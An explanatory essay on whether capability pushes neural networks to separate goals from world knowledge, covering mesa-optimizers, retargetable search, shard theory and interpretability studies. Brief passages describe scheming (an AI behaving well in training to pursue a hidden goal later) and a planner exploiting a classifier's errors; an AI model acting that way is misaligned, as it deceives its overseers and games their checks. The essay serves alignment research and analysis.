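# Does capability push neural networks to separate their goals from their knowledge of the world?

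## What it means for a network to have a separate goal

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers inside it, so nobody designs its internal organisation. Many arguments about advanced AI nevertheless assume that the system has a model of the world, a procedure for planning with that model, and an objective that someone could replace without changing the other two. Researchers disagree about whether training for broad competence tends to produce this arrangement. Some expect a reusable planner with a changeable target to emerge as networks become more capable. Others expect motivation to stay spread over many context-dependent responses, or expect the goal to be separable only where somebody supplies it from outside, for example in a prompt.

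The disagreement bears on the argument that an AI may understand what humans value without caring about it. An AI that predicts and influences people well must have accurate information about what they value. But the outcomes it steers towards depend on its objective, and training may have given it a different objective from the one its builders intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a short version of this argument in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the AI to people who study evolutionary biology, who learn what process built them but do not then spend their lives donating to sperm and egg banks. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But he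 notes that current models learn such concepts very early, from human writing, and offers this as a reason to doubt part of Yudkowsky and Soares's wider case.

The argument probably doesn't need a network to keep its knowledge in one place and its goal in another, like a map and a slip of paper with the destination on it. That picture combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

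### Networks, rewards and objectives

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterward. The network's activations are the intermediate values it computes from an input, so they change with each input.

Suppose a network controls an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with one marked square. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and its task is to reach the marked square. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model on such grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and wrote its policy as π(a | s) = P(A<sub>t</sub> = a | S<sub>t</sub> = s), the probability of taking action a in state s. On an open grid with a fixed mark, the state is just the agent's position.

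Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The programmers write a reward function, which here gives 1 for arriving at the marked square and 0 otherwise. After the agent acts, the training algorithm computes the reward and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. In policy gradient methods, each adjustment is a small step θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where θ is the weights, J(θ) is the expected total reward and α sets the step size.

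The reward is part of the training algorithm and need not appear anywhere inside the trained network. The finished network will walk to the marked square even if no one is still computing a reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, makes this point and argues that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. Turner acknowledges that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Those proofs assume very thorough exploration, which is feasible on 49 squares but not in the real world.

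A network's objective, if it has one, is distinct from its training reward. An objective is whatever inside a system ranks outcomes and so determines which one the system steers towards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary for this distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is also an optimizer ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion its own search uses is the mesa-objective. An agent trained in mazes where every door was red might have "reach a door" or "reach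 something red" as its mesa-objective, and it would take a maze with blue doors to reveal the difference.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap, which runs no search, has one in the trivial sense that it does what bottle caps do.

### Three agents with the same behaviour

We can compare three agents that take exactly the same routes to the mark when it is in column 6, row 2, counting rows from the bottom.

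The table agent stores 48 entries, one for every square except the marked one. For example, the entry for column 3, row 5 is "right". The agent looks up its position and makes the listed move. No entry records the destination, although someone who drew all the entries as arrows would see them converge on it.

The planner agent has a world model, which is the rule for how each move changes its position. It also has a variable that holds its target, "column 6, row 2", and a search procedure that finds the shortest route there, preferring horizontal moves when routes are equally short. If we change the variable to "column 2, row 6", the agent goes to the new square at the first attempt.

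The reflex agent has four local rules: in columns 1 to 5, step right; in column 7, step left; in column 6 above row 2, step down; in column 6 below row 2, step up. Its destination, column 6, row 2, is implicit in the boundaries of these rules. Sending the agent to column 2, row 6 instead means rewriting all four.

Only the planner agent is a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and they state that a purely tabular model can never be one. Psychologists make a similar distinction in animals. In the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Raymond Dolan and Peter Dayan count behaviour as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and if the animal desires that outcome when it chooses. Habits are responses to a stimulus that don't depend on this knowledge or desire.

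We can't tell the three agents apart by watching them walk to column 6, row 2, however often we watch. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair asks under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, by which he means roughly a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. A look-up table could reproduce any policy that performs well. Simple rules can also work surprisingly well. For example, "stay against the left wall" solves every loop-free maze without any planning.

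Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that looking inside a system will not settle what its goal is either. They consider a mouse that heads for cheese in a grid. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and they see no general way to choose between such descriptions. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. The planner agent has the same problem once a learned code replaces its labelled variable, because "column 6, row 2", "the marked square" and "the red thing" all fit the training data. But a claim about separability doesn't have to identify the one true goal. It can be about how behaviour changes when someone changes a specific part, and experiments can test this, at least for the alternatives the experimenter thinks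 to try.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who describes a network's goal as separate from its knowledge could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, can recover the goal, whether or not the network uses it | Measure the probe's accuracy on new cases |
| Causally separable | Some intervention changes the target and leaves the other functions intact | Edit the network and compare its behaviour |
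| Structurally modular | The weights divide into groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them | Analyse the pattern of connections |
| Retargetable | After a small change to one part, the network pursues a new target competently, with no retraining of the rest | Try many new targets and count successes |

Decodability is the weakest criterion for a separate goal. Suppose the reflex agent receives a picture of the whole grid, and the mark stayed at column 6, row 2 throughout training. An experimenter now moves the mark around. The network's early activations still carry a copy of the picture, so a probe recovers the mark's location almost perfectly. But the agent's rules ignore that part of the picture, and it keeps walking to column 6, row 2. Editing the decoded location would not change the agent's behaviour, and there is no part of the network that could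 be used to send it elsewhere. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that, in general, a successful probe is no evidence for or against the network's use of the information. It proposes removing the information and seeing whether behaviour changes.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it navigated text versions of such grids. The probes recovered 83 to 99% of goal squares, though they also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This did not change the model's actions when they edited a single layer at the positions they had probed, but it did when they edited all layers at once at certain positions in the text. So the model probably uses this information, but the researchers did not find a place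 where editing it changes only the model's target.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in another model and broke the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe. This is a small study of one probe in one model, and it concerns truth rather than goals.

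Causal separability is a stronger condition than decodability, but it does not require a module. The planner agent could store its current column p and its target column g across two units, with one holding the sum p + g and the other holding the difference p − g. With the agent in column 3 and the target in column 6, the units hold 9 and −3. Later layers can recover both numbers, because half the sum of the two units is p and half their difference is g. An experimenter can move the target to column 2 by setting the units to 5 and 1. This leaves the agent's record of its own position unchanged, and the planning runs as before. Yet neither unit holds the target alone, and each connects to everything that uses either number.

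The same trick works with thousands of units, however dense the weights are. Suppose z lists the separate quantities and the network stores h = Rz, where R is an invertible matrix that mixes them all together. A next layer with weights WR<sup>−1</sup> then computes exactly what W would have computed from z. Adding R·Δz to the activations changes z by Δz, so any quantity can be changed without changing the others.

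*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in a 64-layer model. It located the next step of a multi-step coding task in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, scattered over layers 28 to 55. When the researchers copied those outputs into the model as it worked on a program in a different programming language, it wrote the same operation there about 87% of the time, under grading that gave credit for partial versions.

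Structural modularity can also occur without functional modularity. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two small networks by a controllable fraction p of the possible connections. Each network received one handwritten digit, and the pair had to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. Passing a single bit between the networks would have been enough to solve the task. The standard modularity score, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. Here it equals ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), so it cannot exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.35, with roughly 18% of the cross-connections in place, the two networks showed little or no specialisation in their own digits. On two of the paper's three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. These were toy networks with a structure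 imposed by hand, but they show that clusters in the wiring are poor evidence that the clusters do different jobs.

Retargetability also requires that the goal can be set to a wide range of targets. An agent might have two sets of reflexes, one leading to column 6, row 2 and the other to column 2, row 6, with a single unit that selects between them. Flipping the unit changes the target cleanly, so the choice of target is causally separable, but no setting of the unit will take the agent to a third square. In real networks, retargetability is a matter of degree. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. When the researchers changed one of the 32,768 activations at a middle layer, the agent often headed for the place that the edit indicated. The cheese had always been in the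 top-right corner during training, and squares far from the route to that corner were harder to reach this way. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, and Mini and colleagues inferred that other, unidentified circuits also tracked the cheese.

The map and the slip of paper illustrate a goal module: a localised part of the network that holds the objective and that someone can change while the rest keeps working. Saying that a network has a goal module is a much stronger claim than any single row of the table.

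### What "capability pressure" covers

The idea that capability pushes networks towards separate goals draws on several different pressures, and they do not all point the same way.

One is the number of tasks. If the mark can be on any of the 49 squares, the table agent needs 49 × 48 = 2,352 entries. If each of the other 47 squares may also be a wall, there are 2<sup>47</sup> layouts, about 140 trillion, for every pair of starting square and mark. Hubinger and colleagues expect such diversity to favour search, because a search works out the right action for each case as it arises, whereas training has to produce rules in advance that cover every case.

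Limited parameters add to this. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even an optimally compressed table grows with its number of entries, while a planner needs only a new value in its target variable. The case for emergent planners depends heavily on this difference. Longer horizons may have a similar effect. Altair expects planners to outperform simple heuristics as policies run for longer, but he presents this as an open problem and has not yet stated it as a precise conjecture. He leaves open the possibility that some policies with no agent structure perform perfectly in the limit.

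The pressure to be consistent acts first on behaviour. An agent whose reflexes send it right from column 5 and left from column 6 will shuttle between the two columns and collect no reward, so training tends to remove such conflicts. The table agent already has no such conflicts, even though it contains no objective.

Limited computation favours the table agent over the planner. A naive search from the top-left corner of the grid to column 6, row 2 would try about a million (4<sup>10</sup>) sequences of moves. A sensible search visits at most 49 squares, and the table agent needs only one look-up. Hubinger and colleagues predict that a penalty on running time will disfavour mesa-optimizers, because it favours working out good responses during training and storing them. A network that must answer within a fixed number of layers is always under that kind of penalty.

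## The view that general problem-solving produces a reusable planner with a changeable target

Some researchers expect networks that train on enough different problems to end up like the planner agent, with one planning procedure for everything and a target that someone could change. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for this in two 2022 posts. In one of them, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), he starts with a man he calls Benito. Within a couple of years, Benito's job required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a web forum and ship books abroad by Christmas. He did these things decently, even though he did most of them only once. So something in Benito can take an almost arbitrary goal and work out a plan for it.

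Wentworth calls this general-purpose search, a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process covers only the planning part of problem-solving, not gathering information, building a world model or carrying out the plan. It doesn't have to solve every problem that someone could write down, since no efficient procedure could.

### Subproblems and relaxed problems

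A person planning a trip to the grocery store hardly ever compares complete plans. If her calendar is nearly full, she looks for a free slot first. If there are a dozen stores, she leaves the choice of store until she knows where she will be. If she then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day. People who doubt that networks will learn to search often picture a different procedure, which generates whole plans, scores them and keeps the best. Wentworth calls this "babble and prune" and agrees that it is usually very inefficient.

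Route-finding programs work similarly. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland. It can find each of these routes with the same procedure, given a different start or end. A procedure that calls itself on smaller problems like this is recursive, and it has to accept new targets because each subproblem has its own.

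A planner also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. Wentworth argues that these needn't tie it to one goal, because it can generate them by relaxing the problem at hand. It ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance gives a quick estimate of how far away the exit is. The standard search algorithm A* uses such estimates. It extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of g + h, where g is the length of the route so far and h is the estimated distance left. Removing walls can't make the best route longer, so h is never too high, which ensures that A* finds a shortest route.

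Straight-line distance is useful for any start and end in the maze. Likewise, "find a free slot first" helps a busy person plan meetings, workouts and vacations, though it wouldn't help someone with time to spare. Wentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. One reason he gives is that the same few stable constraints in an environment, such as physical laws and shortages of time or money, tend to limit many different plans. The other is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a small number of summary quantities, so controlling those quantities helps with many goals. If he is right, most of a planner's heuristics would still work after someone changed its target.

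### "Just retarget the search"

In his other post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes using this structure to control an AI. Researchers with good enough tools for reading a network's internals would find its search process and its concept of what they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. They would then make that concept the target of the search.

This would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, because people would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to decide which target to choose. Wentworth guesses that an AI's internal concepts could express "user intention" more easily than "human values". He also thinks researchers would probably have to reset the target repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed. He would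 not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The proposal assumes that the AI has suitable concepts and that its search is retargetable. Wentworth suggests that if either assumption fails, the system might not be very dangerous. But this is reassuring only if dangerous capability requires a retargetable search, and his critics don't accept that it does.

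### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that diverse tasks favour search, and they made the argument precise with a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies or plans still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and use the rest to tune the network's responses directly. If the environment contains N situations that all need completely different responses, the tuning has to be divided N ways. The search, however, applies in full to whichever situation comes up. So each situation receives

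(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this as large as possible. At that point f′(x) = N, meaning that one more bit of search would cost N bits to build.

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1, and search adds almost nothing to the 5,000 bits that each situation gets from tuning. With 100 situations, tuning alone would provide 100 bits each, and the best x is 50. Building that much search takes 2,500 bits, which leaves 75 bits of tuning per situation. With the 50 bits from search, each situation gets 125.

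Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful of these is probably that the situations have nothing in common. A rule like "stay against the left wall" works in thousands of mazes, so far fewer situations may need separate tuning than the model suggests.

They also argue that training tends to favour simple networks, and that a search procedure can be a short way of specifying complicated behaviour. If a maze is long enough, a list of its turns is longer than a general program for solving mazes, so training on that one maze might produce a network that can solve all of them. Wentworth similarly argues that when a policy needs fewer parameters, the others are free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

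Both arguments support search, but a network could search with a single built-in target. Wentworth argues for a changeable target on the grounds that search is recursive, and one planner that accepts any subproblem is more compact than a separate planner for each. *Searching for Search*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, agrees that a system trained on only one target could benefit from a retargetable search if it worked through subgoals. It also argues that training could favor a self-contained search module. When many parts of a network depend on each other, most changes to the weights break something, whereas a self-contained module can change as long as its connections to the rest still work.

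### Counting the parameters

The strength of the compression argument depends on the number of goals. For an agent with four possible moves in a maze of 100 squares, a table with an entry for every pair of start and goal has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A planner needs a transition model, which records where each move leads from each square and has 100 × 4 = 400 entries. It also needs a planning routine of fixed size and one number to index the goal.

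If training involves only one goal, the table needs 100 entries, fewer than the transition model alone. With G goals, the table needs 100G entries and the planner needs 401 + C, where C is the size of the planning routine. If C is 1,000, the planner is smaller from 15 goals upward. With all 100 goals, it needs 1,401 entries and the table needs 10,000. A bigger maze widens the planner's advantage when there are many goals, but with four or fewer the table is smaller for a maze of any size, even if C is zero.

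This count applies when the agent has to remember the maze. If the maze is part of its input, the planner no longer needs the 400 entries, and for a large enough maze it can be smaller than the table even with one goal. That is why Hubinger and colleagues could get a general solver from a single maze. The count also leaves out running time, and the table runs faster than the planner.

G also depends on what counts as a goal. A network might receive reward only for leaving through one exit, but have to collect keys from 20 different places first. If it treats each of these places as a target, G is 21, although the programmers specified only one goal. Recursion adds these intermediate targets to Wentworth's argument, so it contributes nothing in a simple environment where no intermediate targets are useful.

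### From a shared planner to a single goal

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the same forum as Wentworth, describes how a network might develop such a planner in stages. *Convergence Towards World-Models* starts with a system that receives feedback from its environment but no information about which features the feedback depends on. If the rewarded variable is several causal steps away from the agent's actions, the best action depends on everything that could interfere along the way, so tracking more of the environment allows better heuristics. Ruthenis concludes that such systems converge towards complete world models. This seems too strong for a network of limited size, which gains nothing by modelling features that never affect its reward. However, later theorems show that some kinds of competence require a world model.

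On this account, the network starts with many separate heuristics. Some contain small planners, such as one that looks for winning chess moves. A single search over the whole world model could do the work of all these planners, and Ruthenis expects the heuristics to end up sharing such a search because this saves memory.

A network with a shared planner can still have several goals. The planner might take its goal from whichever heuristic is active, so that the agent pursues a mixture of goals, perhaps inconsistently. Or the network might average its heuristics' goals and pursue the result consistently. The goals may also be poor proxies for the reward. If an early heuristic controls something that usually correlates with reward, a later heuristic aimed at the reward itself may improve performance too little to replace it.

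In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis argues that training wouldn't simply point the planner at the reward, because the older heuristics contain a lot of knowledge that is not in the world model. A planner that bypassed them would do worse for a while, and gradient descent won't produce one because it makes small changes that help immediately. At first, the heuristics control the planner by giving it problems, steering it away from certain plans or overriding its output. Fear, for example, can keep someone from even considering a plan. Later the planner works out what the heuristics were for and merges their goals into a shorter list.

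Ruthenis thinks this process ends in a wrapper-mind, a general planner controlled by one fixed goal. He argues that a single goal is faster to consult than a long list of contextual ones and carries over better to unfamiliar situations. It also keeps the agent from working against itself, which is the problem the coherence arguments address.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022) opposed this picture in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. In the later discussion under *in defense of wrapper minds*, Ruthenis argues that in a diverse enough environment, the heuristics an agent needs won't all fit in memory. The agent must then generate new ones as it goes, and whatever generates them has to rank above the old ones. A commenter questions this ranking, because the agent's existing context-dependent motivations could activate the generator when needed, and the agent could then store the result and carry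 on as before. The commenter quotes nostalgebraist's view that human capabilities are general tools that can be "plugged in" to many goals without a fixed goal in charge. Ruthenis's argument gives a good reason to expect a general planner, but it doesn't show that one goal has to govern it.

### Heuristics that work for only one goal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the main objections in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He first argued that a model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the computation has gone into producing good candidates, and changing the criterion for the final choice wouldn't change how the model produces them. When Wentworth brought up A*, Shah replied that a powerful system's heuristics would be very specific to its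 goal, so anyone who changed the target would have to change the heuristics as well.

Wentworth answered with relaxation and with the claim that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. Shah then separated two designs that he and Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the network contains a search subroutine, and other parts of the network set the problems. In the other, the whole network is a search for one final goal. That goal never changes during training, so Shah saw nothing to stop gradient descent from filling the network with shortcuts for it.

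If the maze has only one exit, the best heuristic is a list of the true distances from all 100 squares to that exit. A planner with this list never explores a wrong turn, because it can always step to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. But the list is another table with 100 entries, and it is useless for any other exit. So even if a planner emerged early in training, further training on one goal could turn it into something like the table agent, with no loss of performance along the way.

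Wentworth replied that he meant the subroutine. Researchers would only need to change the target of what he called the "outermost call", the search for the final goal, and the planner could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network might have this design, and he saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

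They also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget a human adult. Shah doubted it, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible in principle, but said the result would be quite different from a normal human. He thought most people rarely use their general-purpose search and mostly rely on stored solutions.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with evaluation heuristics specialised for winning. Suppose we want it to keep as many pawns as possible until the end of the game. The rules of chess and the search procedure still apply, but judgments about which positions tend to win are no longer a good guide, and someone would have to recompute the table of solved endgames. The engine is therefore not retargetable, even though its target is causally separable.

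Wentworth's argument applies least to a chess engine, because it has only one goal. In the comments, a defender of his view replied that the AIs that matter most will generalise widely and can't be that specialised. The critic answered that a fully general system can still be much better at some goals than others. People could devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are far better at pursuing status. An AI retargeted to human values might likewise pursue them clumsily and lose out to AIs that pursue measurable rewards. The defender thought this would matter less if people could retarget all the relevant AIs, which could then serve human values inefficiently but well enough.

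### Whether gradient descent selects for search

Shortly before Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov had argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, because a network has a fixed budget of computation for each answer and any it spends on search is unavailable for better heuristics. In the comments on the post, he accepted that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for inner search, and said he had moved substantially towards expecting algorithms like A* to emerge. He thought recursion was an even stronger argument, but only for networks that can run the same layers repeatedly, which standard transformers (the networks behind current language models) do not do.

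Vendrov continued to reject the compression argument. Gradient descent usually runs with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights rather than the length of the program that the network implements. For example, 10,000 weights of 0.01 incur the same penalty as a single weight of 1. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be closely related, because networks with fewer independent features occupy broader regions of the space of possible weights. He offered this as work in progress. Ordinary training does not count parameters, so the parameter count above is weaker evidence about real networks than it looks.

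*Searching for Search* raises two further problems for transformers. A transformer passes information through its layers only once for each word, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. A layer also can't call itself, so a network that needs the same search subroutine ten times in a row has to learn ten copies of it. In the maze, this would multiply the size C of the planning routine by the number of steps.

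A recent theoretical result weakens the objection about depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> steps ahead, which is 33 steps with 8 layers and 513 with 12. Gradient-based training can find this construction if the training examples are suitably chosen and spell out the steps of the search. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also take more serial steps, since the limit applies to each word they write and not to the whole answer. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to store and recall intermediate results would favour search.

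Hubinger and colleagues also argued that gradient descent may be unable to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, because half of one may be no better than none. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this does not always prevent gradient descent from finding search. A transformer agent learns to search trees even though it receives reward only at the end, and after a curriculum of shallow trees it can search deep ones. When some goals are more common than others and later rewards count for less, training also pushes the agent to search in a ranked order. This order reflects the goals the agent had in training, which gives some support to Shah. But these proofs are about simplified tasks, and they do not show that gradient descent usually finds search.

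### What each side expects as models grow

Wentworth thinks more capable systems are relatively likely to contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective. He also thinks general ability could jump when a network that already has many general heuristics acquires general-purpose search. If he is right, larger models should be easier to retarget and should lose less performance when given an unfamiliar goal.

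Shah's view implies that as networks grow, they will mostly gain better heuristics for the domains that training covers. Search would help a little, and changing the target would still greatly reduce performance. The commenter who raised the chess engine expects general AIs to have very uneven skills and to build specialised tools for particular tasks, much as people do. Ruthenis expects a single goal to take over eventually, but he allows for a long period in which heuristics steer the planner.

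The early evidence on scale fits parts of both accounts. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones were better at preparing for a word they had not yet written, though even these seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about upcoming text in larger models from three families, but the places where editing this information changed the output varied by model. If that holds for planning in general, researchers would have to locate the search again in every new model before they could retarget it.

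## The view that motivation stays spread across context-dependent responses

A network could have an excellent planner and still have no single objective for someone to change. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner call their version of this idea shard theory, and first developed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, uses friendship as its example. When a person sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, she has a lasting tendency to seek out friends, strongest in situations like those where it formed. Pope and Turner call this tendency a shard, meaning something that influences decisions when particular contexts activate it.

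Reinforcement learning could produce similar influences in a network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AIs pursue, gives an example from Turner in which an AI has a circuit that makes it reach out whenever trash is near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. The AI doesn't need to represent a clean room as an outcome. Training can build many such circuits for different situations.

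Pope and Turner expect most shards to concern things in the agent's world model and to work by influencing a planner, so a shard can be more than a reflex. A baby's juice shard might call up a memory of juice while the baby is deciding what to do, because doing so led to juice in the past. On the seven-by-seven grid, an agent might head for coins when any are within two squares, for the marked square when it is in view, and otherwise for the nearest wall. All these influences could use the same route-finding procedure. But someone who wanted the agent to go to a new place regardless of the situation would have to change each influence, because no single variable holds the agent's destination.

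So shard theory is compatible with much of Wentworth's case for a general planner, and differs mainly on what controls the planner. Its biggest weakness is that Pope and Turner gave no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a network, so it is hard to say which results would refute the theory.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond to Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be honest, so training will probably produce one of those goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies that networks always memorise their training data and fail on new cases, since far more functions fit the data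 and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalise. In practice, networks usually generalise.

Someone could avoid this comparison by claiming that a network's goal is fundamental and explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. Carlsmith describes a version of it in which an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". Belrose and Pope instead favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many context-activated heuristics and that "goal" is a label people may apply to the resulting behaviour.

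Their main empirical argument is about efficiency. Following the researcher Beren Millidge, they point out that a system with a fully changeable goal has to keep information that matters only for goals it isn't pursuing. It also can't use the kind of goal-specific shortcuts that Shah described. They add that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. These points are a good reason to expect specialisation when training involves few goals, but they are weaker evidence that no modules will form, because a network could develop modules while being trained as a whole. Wentworth replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they ended up very modular.

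Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective might have little to do with what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. For very large N, they expect the planner to pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans wouldn't give that plan an especially low estimate.

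The example supports their claim that an inner objective need not lead to creative pursuit of that objective. But its objective is causally separable. If we replace the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost, the same system will look for cheap plans.

Goal reductionists also argue, on philosophical grounds, that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. But the table agent and the planner agent behave identically, so a reductionist would assign them the same goal, even though changing one variable redirects only the planner agent. Goal reductionism could therefore be the right account of the word "goal" without settling whether a small change would redirect a given network.

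### How competent a bag of heuristics can be

Research on arithmetic suggests that a large collection of separate rules can do difficult things well. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activations of parts of each model with activations from a different problem and measured how this affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough for it to answer correctly. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely as an answer.

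Several weak rules like this can combine to give a precise answer. Suppose another rule favours results ending in 8, and another favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 is the only number that all of them favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They also examined one model at several points in its training and found no earlier algorithm that the heuristics had replaced. But these models read a number like 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. The researchers acknowledge that models might work differently if they read digits separately.

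*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reached a similar conclusion about an 8-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network receives only a list of moves, yet a probe can recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers edit the recovered position, the network predicts moves that are legal in the edited position. The investigators found 610 neurons that each respond to a group of board patterns that all make the same move legal. The network's top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 times, but a short program that followed the rules would never make a mistake.

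A network can build a usable model of the board out of many local rules, so finding a world model in a network is not evidence against it being a bag of heuristics. But the Othello network was trained on random legal moves and does not play to win, and the arithmetic problems have no long-term target either. Both studies show that heuristics can predict accurately, which is different from steering towards an outcome over many steps.

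### Looking for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to test directly whether networks encode their goals. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points drawn from two Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clusters), but the means and variances differed between tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance on networks outside their training set. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals, because so many different settings of the weights can achieve the same goal. They grant that the result may instead be due to the classifier's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others.

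The result doesn't justify their conclusion. Suppose a network multiplies a number x by a weight a and then by a weight b, and answers "yes" if abx is positive. Task 1 is to say "yes" to positive numbers, and task 2 is to say "yes" to negative ones. A network that has learned task 1 might have (a, b) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and one that has learned task 2 might have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If we plot these four pairs, no straight line separates the two tasks, so a linear classifier can't reliably tell them apart. Yet in each of these networks, changing the sign of b switches the task.

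A non-linear classifier could solve this small case by multiplying a and b. The number of equivalent settings grows very quickly with network size. For example, we can reorder 10 hidden units in 3,628,800 ways without changing what a network does, as long as we move their connections with them. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier was trained on at most 1,000 networks.

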